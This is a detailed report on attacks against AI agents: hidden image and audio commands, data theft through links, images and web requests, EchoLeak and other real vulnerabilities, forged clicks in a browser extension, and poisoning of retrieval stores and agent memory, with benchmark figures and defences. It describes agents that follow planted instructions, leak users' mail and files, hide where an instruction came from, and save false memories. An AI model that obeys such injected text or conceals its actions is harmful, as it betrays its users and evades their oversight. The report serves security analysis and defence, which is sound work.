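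Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. In the command-line demonstration, a user uploaded a picture and the agent emailed data from the user's calendar to the attacker. The agent reached the calendar through an MCP server whose default configuration approved every tool call without asking. Trail of Bits published no success rates, and the companies may have changed their products since.

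A careful user might have looked at the picture first and seen nothing wrong. Vertex AI Studio made this worse by continuing to show the full-size version while the model received the small one. An OCR filter would also miss the hidden instructions if it examined the upload instead of the resized copy. The programme entry for Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a talk on the same attack, lists audio transformations among the preprocessing steps besides resizing that could expose hidden instructions.

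### Commands played over the user's voice

A voice agent can receive a hostile command without its user opening a file or visiting a web page. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studies an attacker who plays a command near the device while the user is talking to it. The attacker knows nothing about the model's weights or the agent's instructions and does not need to time the command precisely.

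The researchers built the test from 200 pairs, each with a harmless request and a hostile command, in eight settings from smart homes to personal finance. They disguised the hostile speech in ten ways, mixed it with the user's speech and played the result to 11 models that understand audio. The models had simulated tools. Another language model judged from their responses and tool calls whether they had followed the hostile command.

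| Disguise of the command | Number of methods | Average attack success rate of each method, across 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to frequencies that people can barely hear or not hear at all | 2 | 70.6% and 81.6% |
| Distorted to sound like noise, or whispered | 5 | 5.8% to 75.5% |
| Audible but hard to follow: speeded up, in dialect or in a foreign language | 3 | 42.3% to 72.4% |

Across all methods and models, the attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time. The average success rate was highest against Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.1%, and lowest against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 27.0%. The lower figure is weak evidence of better security, because Flash-Lite completed only 42% of the harmless requests even without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, and a model that often misunderstands its user will misunderstand an attacker too. These averages also understate the danger from an attacker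 who can pick the best of the ten methods, which succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 92% of the time.

The attacks usually disrupted the user's request. On average, the models completed 76% of requests when there was no attack and 25% when there was one. A user who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has reason to be suspicious, while the victim of a well-hidden text injection may not.

Most of these results come from digitally mixed recordings. In tests with a loudspeaker half a metre from the device, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. In a small test at distances of two to five metres, three other models followed a foreign-language command in 10 of 12 trials.

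The researchers also tested a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers. Commands at inaudible frequencies succeeded about 60% of the time, and the volunteers seldom noticed them. Playing these commands required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. Commands spoken in a dialect need no such equipment, and volunteers often heard them without understanding them.

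### What conversion, re-encoding and cross-checking achieve

A system can replace each picture with a written description so that text filters can check it for attacks. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend descriptions tailored to the user's question, though they did not test them. Pixel changes would then no longer act directly on the model that calls the tools. But a model has to write the description, and the attacks on closed models make this kind of model describe the wrong thing. If a picture contains an attacker's written instruction, an accurate description may also repeat it. Each picture requires another model call, and the description may leave out details that matter, such as the position of a button or which price belongs to which product.

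Re-encoding means compressing, resizing or slightly shifting an image before the model receives it. The AgentHijack patches are sensitive to position and web rendering, which suggests that re-encoding could break many computed changes. But an attacker who expects re-encoding can account for it during optimisation. Aichberger and colleagues allowed for resizing when they trained their patches, and Jia and colleagues allowed for changes in brightness and colour. Re-encoding does not remove large readable text, and strong compression can make the small print in a genuine document illegible. Resizing can also create the attack that Trail of Bits described.

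For that attack, Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and always showing users the exact image the model receives. A size limit is easy to add, but people with large scans will have to resize them first. A preview helps only if someone looks at it, and nobody previews the screenshots an agent takes while working alone. A preview also would not expose a malicious image patch, which looks much the same to a person before and after processing.

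Cross-checking means looking for a mismatch between an agent's next action and its user's request. Aichberger and colleagues suggest a verifier that receives only the request and the proposed actions, so a patch in an image cannot act on it directly. They did not test this. If the purchasing manager asks for a supplier's total, the assistant may have good reason to open an attachment that the manager never mentioned, but a verifier without access to the email has little basis for approving that action. The verifier would also have to examine the details of each action. In AgentHijack, a rule against opening the terminal would have blocked every harmless task along with the attacks, whereas a check for commands that copy keys or stop services could distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues propose such checks for terminal commands, file copying and configuration changes, but did not measure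 their effectiveness either. Some designs for computer-use agents go further and separate planning from reading untrusted screens.

Developers could also train models on malicious images. Adel Bibi, who helped develop the malicious image patches, told Scientific American that retraining on stronger patches could make models more robust and would be one layer of defence.

Liu, Li and colleagues built and tested their own cross-check for sound. Their software separates the main voice in a recording from the sound beneath it, checks whether both come from the same speaker, and transcribes the weaker one. It blocks the request if a second speaker seems to be saying something meaningful. The mean attack success rate across the ten methods, calculated from the published figures, fell from 49.4% to 13.9%. The check worked best on one of the near-inaudible methods, where the rate fell from 70.6%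 to 2.3%. Against ultrasonic commands, the rate fell only from 81.6% to 34.0%.

The check needs no stored sample of the user's voice, so it suits a device that several people share, but for the same reason it cannot tell a hostile command from ordinary conversation nearby. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of harmless requests amid the noise of a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm flagged requests, which would interrupt about one in three harmless requests in that meeting. They also expect the check to be less reliable if an attacker replays or clones the user's voice, but have not yet tested this.

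## How does a misled agent leak data or do damage?

A misled agent does harm with permissions it already has. It opens files and sends messages as its user is allowed to, but for the attacker's purposes. To steal data, the attacker must also get the agent to move it somewhere the attacker can read it, which is called exfiltration. Deleting files or paying a false invoice doesn't require this step.

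### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the records.

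Nobody had broken in, and the compiler had worked as its programmers intended. But it had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Hardy considered making the compiler check file names, but a rule that protected the billing file would miss other sensitive files, and broader rules blocked legitimate work. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not have supplied one for it.

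The office assistant has the same problem as the compiler. The manager's account lets it read the list of supplier bank details, and a stranger's email may ask for that list. The problem is harder to fix in the assistant. A programmer could have changed the compiler to track which file name came from the user, but the program around a model has no comparable way to tell whether a tool call resulted from the manager's request or from the email.

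In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined a system free of such attacks and related the definition to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted data or actions. The assistant lacks this property whenever a stranger's email can affect which tool calls it makes.

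### Why the logs look normal

An access log typically records who opened a file, when, and whether the system allowed it. If the assistant opens the bank details because of a hostile email, the log shows the manager's account, a file the manager may read and a successful request. The entry would be the same if the manager had asked for the file, because the file server receives no information about whose words led to the request.

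In 2026 the security company LayerX found a flaw it named ClaudeBleed, which let other browser extensions control Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. CyberScoop reported that defenders often see nothing obviously malicious in such an attack, and that an attacker can tell the model to delete emails and other evidence afterwards.

The outgoing request may not appear in a company's logs either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages, add their data to a web address and visit it. The agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring software on the company's computers could miss it. Researchers reported the flaw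 in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The case was a demonstration and does not show that real users were attacked.

David C recommends recording tool calls and possibly the model's full input. These records are more useful here because they can contain both the hostile email and the file request that followed it, so an investigator can connect the two.

### Three conditions for theft

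Willison (2025) argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside.

A single tool can give an agent access to private data, expose it to untrusted content and let it send data out. A mailbox contains private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could open private code repositories, read public issue reports filed by anyone and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed the private material.

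He also lists 14 earlier cases of this kind of theft in AI products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. All were found by people testing or studying the products, or were reported publicly. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. Closing it stopped the theft even if the model still followed hostile text, which supports the third condition.

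The three conditions are a good way to identify systems that need attention. Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all of them, which is too strong for a single attempt against many models. In INFUSE, only about a fifth of attacks succeeded, even without added defences. But an attacker can send many emails, so the risk remains.

A misled agent can also do damage without leaking data. Tymshare lost its billing records, though no data left the company. One of the web pages that Forcepoint found contained instructions for agents to delete what appeared to be backups, and in Zscaler's test four models paid a false licence fee. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) collects other examples. Researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google Assistant operate smart home devices, and Trail of Bits used a GitHub issue to make GitHub Copilot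 insert a hidden security hole into a software project. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer about $47,000.

To do this kind of damage, an attacker needs only a way to influence the agent and for the agent to have a tool that can change something. An office assistant that could not send data out could still delete the manager's files. Many people have already given agents the necessary access. According to a 2026 report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, cited in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

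### How data gets out

Many leaks use an ordinary web address. An address can include extra text after the site's name, and the site's server receives that text when a program requests the address. If an attacker gets the model to write an address containing a secret, the secret leaks when a program or a person opens it, even if the server returns nothing.

A misled agent can leak data by putting it in the address of an image or a link. A browser usually loads the images in a chat answer automatically, whereas the user has to click a link. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a hostile email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user could not see. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Other features can also load images. According to Willison, the coding tool Cursor could draw diagrams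 that contained image addresses, which let an attacker take data out invisibly.

Developers often allow images only from an approved list of sites, but this fails if an approved site stores or forwards data for strangers. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison describes a hostile email that made the assistant in the email program Superhuman send material from dozens of other messages, including financial and medical information, to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from Google's documents site, and a form on that site saves data that arrives in an image request. Superhuman has since fixed this. Approved lists can also become outdated. Brodt and colleagues cite ForcedLeak, in which researchers paid $5 for an expired web domain that was still on the list for Salesforce's Agentforce.

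**Web requests.** An agent with a browser can visit the attacker's address itself. Trail of Bits found this when it audited Comet, Perplexity's browser with an AI agent. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a web page that made the agent open Gmail, collect the contents of emails and submit them to an outside address. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company close such gaps before launch.

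**Messages and shared documents.** An agent can email a secret to the attacker or change a document's settings so that the attacker can open it. *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* (Shrivastava) reports that LayerX demonstrated both with ClaudeBleed, through Gmail and Google Drive. Sharing a cloud document doesn't send a copy through the company's network, where a conventional filter might inspect it.

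**Code execution.** An agent that runs code for an attacker can use any connection its computer allows and can install conventional malware. Brodt and colleagues describe attacks on Claude's computer-use feature and on Devin, a coding agent, in which hostile text led the agent to run a malicious program. The program let the attacker control the computer remotely without further use of the model.

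### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails, files and other work material. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant passages and adds them to the context window before the model answers. Aim Labs discovered the flaw and described it in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the steps of the attack from Aim Labs' work.

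The attacker sent an employee an email with no attachment or malware. It passed Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier because its instructions were worded like an ordinary business request to a person. The attacker also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so that the answer would not reveal its source. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved it alongside internal material.

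The hostile text contained instructions for Copilot to put sensitive details from the context window into a web address in its answer. Copilot's filter for removing outside links recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting notation Copilot used, but missed another valid form. At this stage, the data would leave only if the employee clicked the link.

So that the employee wouldn't have to click, the researchers had Copilot write the address as an image, which the browser would load automatically. A content security policy, which limits the sites a page can load material from, blocked the attacker's site. But it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetched previews of other web pages. The researchers routed the image request through that service, so the browser sent the request to Microsoft, and the service passed the address and the secret in it to the attacker's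 server.

Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" attack because the victim did not have to open the email or click anything in it. The attack still worked only if the victim used Copilot and its search retrieved the email. The attacker could not query Copilot directly but could make retrieval more likely by choosing a common topic for the email.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had begun to fix it by April and finished in May with a change on its own servers, so customers did not have to act. The flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. These changes close the route and reduce exposure, but the model can still treat data as instructions.

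Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, but these attacks can be hard to see in logs, so some may have gone unnoticed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

Willison's list includes earlier cases of prompt injection taking data from AI systems in production, so Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak is the first known case is too broad. EchoLeak adds a detailed example of several separate checks failing in sequence. Each check tested for a particular form of wording, link or destination, and the researchers found another form that it allowed.

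### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome can act on websites where its user is logged in. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could start some of the assistant's tasks by imitating a click. The Hacker News (2026) examined the released code and confirmed the flaw.

The flaw remained after Anthropic's response to ClaudeBleed. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had restricted what could be asked of the assistant, but not who could ask. Scripts on the claude.ai website could no longer send the assistant arbitrary text, but they could still start nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. A click on a particular element of the page starts a task. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude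 for Chrome did not check, so any extension with permission to run a script on claude.ai could start a task.

By default, the user still has to approve the task, and Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 in that mode. If the user turns on "Act without asking", the task runs without approval and the score rises to 9.6. Malwarebytes notes that the user may see only a normal-looking session or a brief permission request. Someone who uses the assistant often could easily approve a request that another extension started.

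The forged click exploits a confused deputy through an ordinary software flaw. The model correctly reads the task it receives, which Anthropic wrote, and the flaw appears whether the user selects an Opus, Sonnet or Fable model. The researchers said one line of code would fix it. The same flaw might have had little effect in an extension with few permissions, but Claude for Chrome can read a person's mail and documents.

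Willison's conditions also fit this case poorly, because the attacker supplies a click rather than untrusted content for the model to read. The Hacker News describes a demonstration in which the click starts a task, but does not describe stolen mail reaching an attacker.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying its work on ClaudeBleed already covered the problem. The vulnerable code was still in version 1.0.80, dated 7 July, and there was no patch a week later. Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* noted a new version on 16 July but could not establish whether it fixed the flaw. According to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), Anthropic made the extension generally available to paying users in late August, with built-in defences against prompt injection. Those defences would not stop a forged click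 if they examine only what the model reads.

*ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) describes a related flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature that lets people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. Weizman found that a browser extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on the computer it was installed on, or on another one signed in to the same account. For example, a malicious extension at home could reach a laptop at work. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same design.

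### Email run as code in Manus

An attack on Manus, an AI agent that people can connect to services such as Gmail, used a hostile email and did involve the model. TechRadar reports that the security company Salt Labs first sent Manus an email with hidden instructions. Manus identified the instructions as malicious and told its user. But the researchers concluded that Manus had started to follow them before a security check interrupted it.

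The Salt Labs researchers next sent a simple piece of JavaScript in an unusual encoding. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to read it, but the method it used ran the code on the server where the agent was working. It warned the user only afterwards. The researchers saw the output they expected, which showed that text in an email could run as code, but they did not establish how much of a user's data such code could reach. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says that the attack no longer works.

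An earlier demonstration against Manus made an internal service public. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a tool that could open a port (a numbered connection point) on the agent's machine to the internet. A prompt injection could make Manus use the tool without asking its user. The machine also ran a code editor with a web login page, and the editor's password was in a local file. An attacker who obtained that password could then log in from outside instead of waiting for the agent to send each piece of data.

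Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a similar attack, in which instructions hidden in an email led Claude for Chrome to use its JavaScript tool. The researchers extended the attack until they could take over accounts on several platforms. Requiring approval to read an email therefore offers little protection if the agent can run code as part of the same task.

### The promptware kill chain

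Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks like these have come to resemble malware, and they call the hostile prompts "promptware". They describe the attacks with a kill chain, a security model that divides an attack into stages so defenders can look for places to interrupt it. An attack can skip stages or carry out several at once.

They applied the model to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below come from their list of cases.

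| Stage | What happens | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile instructions enter the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The instructions overcome the model's training or other restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The attack uses the model to find out what data and tools are available | 1 |
| Persistence | Hostile instructions remain in stored content or memory for later use | 17 |
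| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, runs code or causes other harm | 36 |

The paper's abstract reports that at least 21 attacks reached four or more stages. Its detailed counts give 22, of which 13 stopped at four stages and 9 at five. These attacks made up 0 of 3 in 2023, 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 to January 2026.

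Brodt and colleagues see a steady increase in complexity, but the change since 2024 is small, from 58% of cases to 71%, and the share with five stages rose only from 25% to 29%. With so few cases, chance could explain these differences. Brodt and colleagues also chose "prominent" cases, most of them demonstrations by security researchers, who have good reason to publish their most elaborate attacks. The figures therefore cannot show how often criminals use such attacks or how many stages a typical attack has.

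A four-stage attack can also be simpler than it sounds. EchoLeak counts as four stages, including persistence, because its email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, as any unread email would. An instruction in an agent's long-term memory counts as persistence too, but it gives the attacker much more influence because it can affect every later session.

The model is more useful for finding gaps in a particular system. An agent with no lasting memory and no access to other applications gives an attacker fewer ways to continue after the first injection. Brodt and colleagues also compared published defences by stage and found that researchers had concentrated on stopping hostile instructions from entering or overcoming the AI model's restrictions. They found only three types of defence against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance.

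## What happens when hostile content is stored and read again later?

Agents read stored text from document stores and persistent memory. A document store holds files, emails and web pages that a RAG system searches before the model answers. Persistent memory holds notes that an agent saves in one session and reads again in later ones. Hostile text in either can affect an agent long after it arrives, as in EchoLeak.

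### How retrieval selects what the model reads

A RAG system prepares its documents in advance. Software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts the question into a vector too, and the system compares it with the stored vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

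cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is a passage's vector. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system copies the k most similar passages into the context window, and the model answers from everything in the window.

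Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the ranking. Suppose the purchasing manager asks the office assistant which bank account a supplier uses, and the question's vector is (3, 4).

| Stored passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's email about the supplier's "new" account | (5, 12) | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| Genuine payment record | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
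| Old email about a delivery | (12, 5) | 56/65 = 0.86 |
| Canteen menu | (1, 0) | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The model receives both the attacker's email and the genuine record if k is 2, but only the attacker's email if k is 1. A second hostile email with a similar vector would push the genuine record into third place. The calculation does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

A poisoned passage must therefore meet two conditions. It must rank among the top k passages for the victim's question, and it must then change the model's answer:

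P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(answer changes, given retrieval)

The best-known early attack of this kind is PoisonedRAG, from 2024. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PoisonedRAG and related attacks could control a RAG system's answers with a few specially written documents. The models of that time are out of date, but the two conditions apply to any system that ranks passages by similarity.

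Wang and colleagues' experiments show why the first condition matters. They added one false entry to RAG stores that each held 2,000 harmless ones. Without wording designed for retrieval, the entry was stored every time but never ranked first for a test question, and the attack never worked. When the entry and the question both contained an optimised phrase, the entry ranked first for 92% to 100% of questions and changed 92% to 99% of the answers.

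### One bad write, many sessions

An agent with persistent memory may save facts about its user, records of past tasks, or instructions for repeating a task. This helps the agent with long projects, but it can also save a stranger's claim and later treat it as its own knowledge.

An instruction hidden in an email normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it. If the agent saves the instruction as a user preference, it can return in any later session. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An obedient agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent with memory might leak all later ones. The attacker has to succeed at one extra step, because the agent must first write the poison to memory:

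P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given writing) × P(agent acts on it, given retrieval)

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested these steps on assistants that handle email and calendars. In one scenario, an email says a colleague's address has changed, and the agent saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models. The agents stored the hostile content in about 98% of attempts. The activation rate, which measures how often the stored content then changed the agent's behaviour, averaged about 60%.

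The attackers had no access to the agents' memory and used a different embedding model from the agents. To make retrieval likely, they compared each hostile message with public company emails on the topic they expected the user to ask about.

The email about the colleague's address contains a false fact instead of a command, and a real colleague with a new address would send much the same message. Torres and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could recognise such messages as prompt injection. ChatGPT detected 85% of the versions with direct instructions but only 6% of those with false facts or polite requests.

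The type of memory also affected the results. ExpeL, which stores successful sequences of actions as examples, had the lowest activation rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. But an ordinary prompt injection worked on ExpeL 92% of the time, while it almost never worked on three of the other systems. A system that is more resistant to poisoned memories can therefore still be more vulnerable to other injections.

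### Four routes into memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four channels through which agents write to long-term memory.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The text itself |
| Standing policy | Material that seems to fit a general rule, such as saving anything relevant | The model's judgement |
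| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session, when the agent summarises what happened | The summary prompt and the model |
| Experience to procedure | A finished task or a solved problem, which the agent saves as a reusable skill | The model's judgement |

Researchers attribute the danger of stored hostile content to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a statement came from. Two others are in the developer's prompts, which often give vague rules about what to save and do not ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources in its summaries.

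The other five weaknesses are in the surrounding software. Nothing checks a memory before the agent saves it. All sources share one context window, and an attacker can trigger compaction by filling that window with text. Nothing inspects a new skill either. Finally, an agent that refines its own skills may treat a hostile step as proven because it ran without an error, and then build further steps around it.

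Dash and colleagues measured the effects with their own benchmark, MPBench, which has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. After each task, a language model checked whether the poison was in the agent's memory. The researchers then made a related request in a new session and checked whether the agent acted on the poison.

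| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: acted on, if written | Hermes: written | Hermes: acted on, if written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition, so that a summary treats the claim as important | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
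| False fact that fits the agent's saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Hostile step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class gives the share of attempts that changed the agent's later behaviour. That share averages about 5% across classes for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the gap probably comes mainly from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

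The results may differ with other models. The test also simplified some deliveries by placing hostile emails, Slack messages and web pages in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A real agent would usually fetch them through a tool.

### Records that look harmless when the agent saves them

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84% of attacks with explicit commands or other recognisable patterns, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or experience. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. Another filter, DataFilter, detected 23% of attacks and wrongly flagged 53% of harmless inputs.

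Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, examined records that become harmful only later. Their benchmark, which is separate from Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name, has 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, a single record is openly harmful, such as a false address for a company's server. At the second, the attacker spreads the claim over several records. One might mention a new server, another its speed and a third its address, and they send work to the attacker only when combined. At the third, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a month-end report.

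Gao and colleagues ran agents based on ten models, several of them from 2024, with and without the poison. The agents gave the correct response in 91% to 97% of cases without it, and the attacker's response in 55% to 67% of cases with it. GPT-5 had both the highest accuracy without poison and the highest corruption rate with it, while the older GPT-4o had the lowest corruption rate. Better general performance therefore did not protect an agent, perhaps because a model that uses its memory well also uses false memories well.

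Hostile content that arrived through tools or other agents consistently did more harm than hostile content in user input. Storage systems that kept passages intact were the most vulnerable, while those that split text into separate facts were less vulnerable.

The table shows the average corruption rate with different defences.

| Defence | Correct responses without poison | Single harmful record | Harmful combination | Dormant record | All attacks |
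|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Perplexity filter | 61.3% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| Ranking by source reliability | 94.0% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 94.0% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Consistency check before writing | 93.7% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model judge before writing | 93.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
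| Combined defences | 93.8% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model rates as improbable, did worst. Its standard form stopped few attacks and greatly reduced accuracy on harmless tasks, but a version that Gao and colleagues adapted lowered the corruption rate to 30.5% with little loss of accuracy.

The consistency check almost eliminated attacks that use a single harmful record. But it runs when the agent writes each record, so it can't account for which other records the agent will later retrieve with it, or in what situation. A stricter check could reject more of the fragments, but it would also reject useful memories, because the fragments often look like legitimate notes.

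### How long poison lasts and how it spreads

In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues followed a hostile tool result through five open-source memory systems. The text appeared once, in the first session, and the agent then continued with ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. The researchers used another model to tune the hostile text to each memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks with poison in the context | Later tasks in which the agent served the attacker's goal | The same, with tuned text |
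|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Before tuning, Mem0 stored some version of the hostile text in 61% of runs. Four other systems did so in at least 97%, so the differences among those four arose mostly after storage. Graphiti, for example, could store the text word for word but leave it out of the facts it returned for a later task. In Letta, tuning raised the retrieval rate from 65% to 72%, but the share of those retrievals that changed the agent's behaviour rose from 24% to 64%.

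Poison can also spread within a store. An agent that acts on a poisoned memory may record what it did, and the new record can repeat the hostile instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, usually alongside the original. In A-MEM with tuned text, 63% of the later tasks that retrieved poison retrieved at least one copy. Several matching records could make a false instruction look like an established practice.

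The poison had less effect in a store that already held about 50 harmless conversations. In sequences of tasks from four areas of work, the agent served the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But a small rate per task adds up over a long sequence, and with Memora the attack worked at least once in 45% of runs.

Wang and colleagues' attack avoids much of this competition between memories. It ties a false claim to an unusual phrase that resembles a name. Memory software tends to preserve such phrases when it rewrites text. The researchers chose the phrase so that texts containing it have vectors close to each other and far from those of other texts. With Mem0, the attack succeeded in 91% to 95% of attempts. In a separate test, the poisoned record ranked first among 7,000 harmless ones more than 95% of the time.

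The record stays dormant unless the phrase appears in a later request, which is a drawback for the attacker. To trigger it, the attacker might put the phrase in a web page or shared document that the victim asks the agent to summarise. A backdoor planted through training data can also wait for a trigger, but here the model is unchanged and deleting the record removes the threat.

### Companies that promote themselves through memory

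Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to influence what assistants remember. Its researchers examined AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. Many of the links were behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future.

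Every case involved a real business, including a security vendor. Free software makes it easy for website owners to add such buttons. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compares it to manipulating search results. A biased recommendation may be harder to notice than a search advertisement because the user may have clicked the button weeks earlier.

These findings are good evidence that companies are attempting this, but not that it works. Microsoft gives no success rate. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

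### Private text in shared stores

Stores can also expose private information when nobody has poisoned them. Suppose the office assistant's company indexes all its shared files. The file server lets only the finance team open the salary list, but the index holds copies of passages from it. If the indexing software does not also copy the access rules, a warehouse employee can ask about pay and receive an answer from the list. The employee needs no hostile prompt, and the file server's log may show only that the indexing program read the file.

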